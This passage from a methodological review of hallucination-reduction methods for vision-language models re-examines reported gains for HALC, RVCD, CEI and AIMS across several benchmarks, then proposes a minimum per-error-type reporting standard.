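*Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee and Song, 2025) tested HALC again on the same four subtasks. Its prompt told the model to describe the picture and then answer MME's question. The table shows how many points HALC gained or lost relative to greedy decoding in each paper.

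| | Original paper, MiniGPT-4 | Retest, MiniGPT-4 | Retest, LLaVA-1.5 | Retest, mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | +10.00 | +30.00 | −31.67 | −13.33 |
| Count | +8.33 | +15.00 | −1.67 | −3.33 |
| Position | +10.00 | +1.67 | +3.33 | −16.67 |
| Colour | +23.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.00 |
| Total | +51.67 | +46.67 | −30.00 | −38.33 |

The total gain on MiniGPT-4 is similar in both papers, but colour accounts for almost half of it in the original paper and none of it in the retest. The other two models did worse with HALC than without it.

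The original results could still be correct, because the retest used different prompts and may have used a different version of MiniGPT-4. With greedy decoding, MiniGPT-4 had a CHAIRs of 30.9% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 20.3% in Lee and Song's. The retest's prompt also seems to have lowered scores considerably. The unaltered LLaVA-1.5 scored only 105 on existence, compared with about 176 in Leng and colleagues' tests. On count, position and colour it scored between 50 and 65, below the 75 expected from guessing, so we can learn very little from HALC's results for LLaVA-1.5 on those subtasks.

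Caption tests allow a fairer comparison. Both papers used the same prompt and repeated samples of 500 COCO images, and Lee and Song followed the HALC paper's settings. The table shows how much HALC reduced CHAIRs and CHAIRi compared with greedy decoding. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture.

| Model | CHAIRs, original | CHAIRs, retest | CHAIRi, original | CHAIRi, retest |
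|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34% | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42% | 24% | 34% | 21% |

HALC reduced CHAIRs on every model in both papers, but by only about half as much in the retest. On CHAIRi, the two papers' results for LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 are fairly close, and mPLUG-Owl2's reduction is slightly larger in the retest. Whether HALC's gains on these two models appear to hold up therefore depends on which metric is reported.

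Lee and Song compared their method, RVCD, with HALC. RVCD uses an object detector to check a draft caption. For each object that the detector can't find, RVCD subtracts the scores that the model produces for a computer-generated picture of that object alone. The MME chart in the main text shows only LLaVA-1.5, where RVCD had the highest total. The appendix gives the results for MiniGPT-4, where HALC beat RVCD on all four subtasks.

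RVCD raised existence scores by 18 to 22 points on all three models, but its effect on position scores ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 17. This is unsurprising, because the detector gives RVCD a list of objects but not their locations.

Retests can also contain mistakes that favour the new method. In Lee and Song's POPE results, HALC and DoLa have the same scores to two decimal places on both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Either HALC's own steps had no effect on these yes/no answers, or the code or the table contains an error.

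Chen and colleagues also report in the HALC paper that choosing the best part of the picture could eliminate over 84.5% of the hallucinations in a pilot study. To find that part, they tried different crops until the wrong word became the right one, so they needed to know the answer in advance. The automatic search succeeded for 54.0% of the questions. Where it failed, the researchers looked for crops by hand, which brought the total to 84.5%. This figure is an upper limit on what perfect cropping might achieve, and some corrections may have been lucky, since trying many crops gives many chances to produce the right word.

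### What fewer hallucinations can cost

A caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) examined how often fixes reduce errors this way. They tested six methods, none of which retrains the model, on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Two of the methods, CAAC and CEI, come from the same research group.

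This gives 18 combinations of method and model. CHAIRs fell in ten of them, but in nine of those ten, recall fell too, so the captions mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell in nine combinations, and coverage fell in eight of those nine. The exception was AFTER on LLaVA-1.5, which raised coverage by 2.7 points. But AFTER includes a small network trained on AMBER, so this gain is weaker evidence than a result on data not used in training.

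Fazli and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall, and 0.70 between AMBER's hallucination rate and coverage. Both figures are for LLaVA-NeXT alone, and each is calculated from seven points (the six methods and the unaltered model). The same calculation gives 0.90 and 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for InstructBLIP, so the pattern is more consistent on CHAIR than on AMBER. The correlations also reflect methods that made captions less cautious, such as VCD, which raised CHAIRs on all three models and recall on two.

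With CEI, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that were wrong, fell from 14.8% to 9.5%, while recall fell from 79.6% to 68.6%. Fazli and colleagues call this trade-off "risk suppression". For every 100 objects the model originally mentioned, it now mentioned roughly 7 fewer invented objects and 12 fewer real ones. CEI therefore removed a larger share of the invented objects than of the real ones, whereas dropping objects at random would have left CHAIRi unchanged. But a model could get the same result by leaving out the objects it was least sure of, without perceiving the picture any better.

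Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone writing a legal record of a photograph might accept losing 12 real objects from the description to remove 7 invented ones, while a blind person who wants to know what is in a room might not. Neither can decide from a headline figure that gives only the hallucination rate.

### Length, context and token limits

Invented objects tend to appear late in a response, so anything that shortens captions can lower CHAIRs. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues argue that length itself isn't the cause. Invented objects appeared earlier in the response when they cropped pictures to about a third of their area, and also when they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for other details. They propose that the model runs out of things it can recognise but keeps writing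 so that the response seems complete.

They also gave each picture five different prompts. About 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five responses, so most of these errors are repeatable and linked to the picture. If this explanation is right, a fix that ends the caption once the model has named what it recognises would prevent many errors without improving the model's perception. Such a fix could still be useful, but it wouldn't help when someone asks about a particular object.

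The limit on caption length can change a model's score more than most fixes do. Chen and colleagues stopped captions at 64 tokens and measured a CHAIRs of about 21% for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Fazli and colleagues used the same model, prompt and decoding but allowed 512 tokens, and measured 46.6%. A 64-token limit also hides any effect a method has on the later part of a long description.

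AIMS's headline result, a 27.1% reduction in CHAIRs, came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with greedy decoding. In that setting, the average caption also became 30% shorter, falling from 404 tokens to 284, and CHAIRi fell by only 9%. Recall fell in all nine of Ma and colleagues' comparisons.

Caption length isn't a reliable measure of coverage, however, because a long caption can consist of general remarks that name few objects. On Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model tested, AIMS lengthened greedy captions from 224 to 250 tokens, but recall fell by 7.1 points. F1, which here combines the precision and recall of the objects mentioned, fell with all three decoding settings on that model. In Fazli and colleagues' tests, AFTER made LLaVA-NeXT's captions 25% longer, while recall fell by 1.8 points.

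Ma and colleagues published recall, F1 and length beside CHAIR, so readers can see the trade-off. Peng and colleagues report three of AMBER's four measures for descriptions and leave out coverage. As other evidence that SENTINEL's captions stayed informative, they had GPT-4o-mini grade the captions' level of detail from 0 to 10. The average rose slightly, from 8.21 to 8.32, but this grade doesn't show how many of the real objects a caption mentions.

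### Effects outside hallucination tests

Fazli and colleagues also used MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions selected so that a model can't answer them from the text alone. It has 250 questions in each of six categories: coarse perception, fine perception, reasoning about objects, logical reasoning, science, and mathematics. Accuracy on fine perception fell in 14 of the 18 combinations, and the researchers conclude that these methods systematically damage this ability.

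The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The average loss was 1.5 points, or about four questions at 0.4 points each. All six methods are also compared with the same baseline for each model, so if the unaltered model happened to guess a few questions correctly, all six would seem to do harm. The unaltered models scored only 27% to 32% on fine perception, where guessing among four options would score 25%, so they had little ability to lose.

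The results are more convincing as evidence against a general improvement. A method that helped models see more accurately should have raised fine perception scores, but only two of the 18 combinations gained more than a point. No method raised the six-category average on all three models. Gains in one category often came with losses in another. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, AGLA, which adds the scores from a partly masked copy of the image, gained 6.4 points on mathematics but lost 10.4 on science.

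MMStar's categories don't match the error types in hallucination tests, so these results can't show how errors about colours, counts or positions changed. Fazli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attributes or relations.

### What recent papers lead with

Four recent papers on fixes (Peng and colleagues, Lee and Song, Zheng and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues) illustrate current practice, though they are too few to represent the field. All four abstracts present the fix as a remedy for object errors, and none mentions counting or position. Only Peng and colleagues' abstract includes a number, the reduction of over 90%.

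"Object hallucination" can also sound broader than what the researchers measured. Lee and Song, like Chen and colleagues before them, define it to include wrong attributes and relations, but CHAIR and POPE test only whether objects are present. AMBER's formula for descriptions likewise counts only objects that are mentioned but not in the image, although Ma and colleagues describe its description test as covering objects, attributes and relations, and Fazli and colleagues say the same of its hallucination rate.

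Three of the four papers rely mainly on models from 2023. Peng and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 for all their main results. Lee and Song used LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, and Zheng and colleagues based their analysis on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4. Ma and colleagues tested one model from 2023 and two newer ones. Some other papers from 2026, such as those on Kestrel and SAVAA, use Qwen3-VL-8B.

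LLaVA-1.5 is still useful for testing because researchers have tried so many methods on it that a new one can be compared with dozens of others without running them all again. But a method that works on this older model may not work on a newer one. In Ma and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, self-introspective decoding (SID) lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 51.4% to 47.6% but raised Qwen3.5-9B's from 47.4% to 59.6%. Qwen3.5-9B's captions also grew from 224 tokens to 403, which may explain much of the increase.

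### The case for one number

Leading with a single figure gives people choosing among dozens of methods a simple way to compare them. If the whole field has agreed on that figure in advance, it also prevents authors from giving fifteen scores equal prominence and then drawing attention to whichever looks best. Scores for individual error types can be very noisy too, especially on tests as small as MME's.

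It makes sense to prioritise existence errors, because they are the easiest to score and because claims about an object's colour or position depend on the object being there. According to Chen and colleagues, most earlier methods concentrated on existence, and their developers assumed that attributes and relations would improve as the model continued its text. SENTINEL improved both as a side effect, which gives that assumption some support.

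The assumption often fails. In Han and colleagues' tests, for example, RLAIF-V's scores on attributes and relations fell. An existence score is worth reporting first, but it can't replace scores for the other error types.

One compromise is to lead with two numbers, the overall change and the change on the worst-affected error type. In Peng and colleagues' AMBER results, HA-DPO and DoLa look almost equal by overall F1, but HA-DPO's worst change is a loss of 1.2 points on state, while DoLa's is a loss of 11.4 points on relations. SENTINEL's worst change is a gain of 1.0 point on action. With the second number, readers would see DoLa's large loss without having to study a full table.

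### A minimum report by error type

The two lead figures need a short table behind them. It should contain at least:

- accuracy before and after the fix, separately for existence, colour or other attributes, count, position or other relations, and reasoning, with the number of questions for each;
- the yes rate before and after, so that readers can tell better answers from a change in how readily the model agrees;
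- CHAIRi, coverage and average length for captions, all under the same token limit;
- greedy decoding as a baseline, including for methods that normally use sampling;
- separate results for each model, including at least one current model, with the average and range given beside any "up to" figure;
- the prompt and settings used for rival methods, and how closely the retest reproduces their published results.

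Most of this requires little extra work. Anyone who runs AMBER's yes/no questions already has separate answers for existence, attributes and relations, and only needs to publish them. Running a current model takes more work, but a researcher could drop one of the older models to offset this.

Small question sets can't reliably detect modest gains. If a fix changes whether the answer is right on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is roughly √(d/n). When d is 0.1, the standard error is about 4 points on the 60 questions in an MME subtask, so the test could easily miss a real 5-point gain. On AMBER's 1,664 relation questions, it is about 0.8 points. At the same d, a test needs around 450 questions per error type to detect a 3-point gain with reasonable confidence (about two standard errors).

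AMBER's relation questions don't cover position, so position needs a separate test. The Visual Spatial Reasoning collection easily has enough examples to score "left of" and "behind" separately from "touching".
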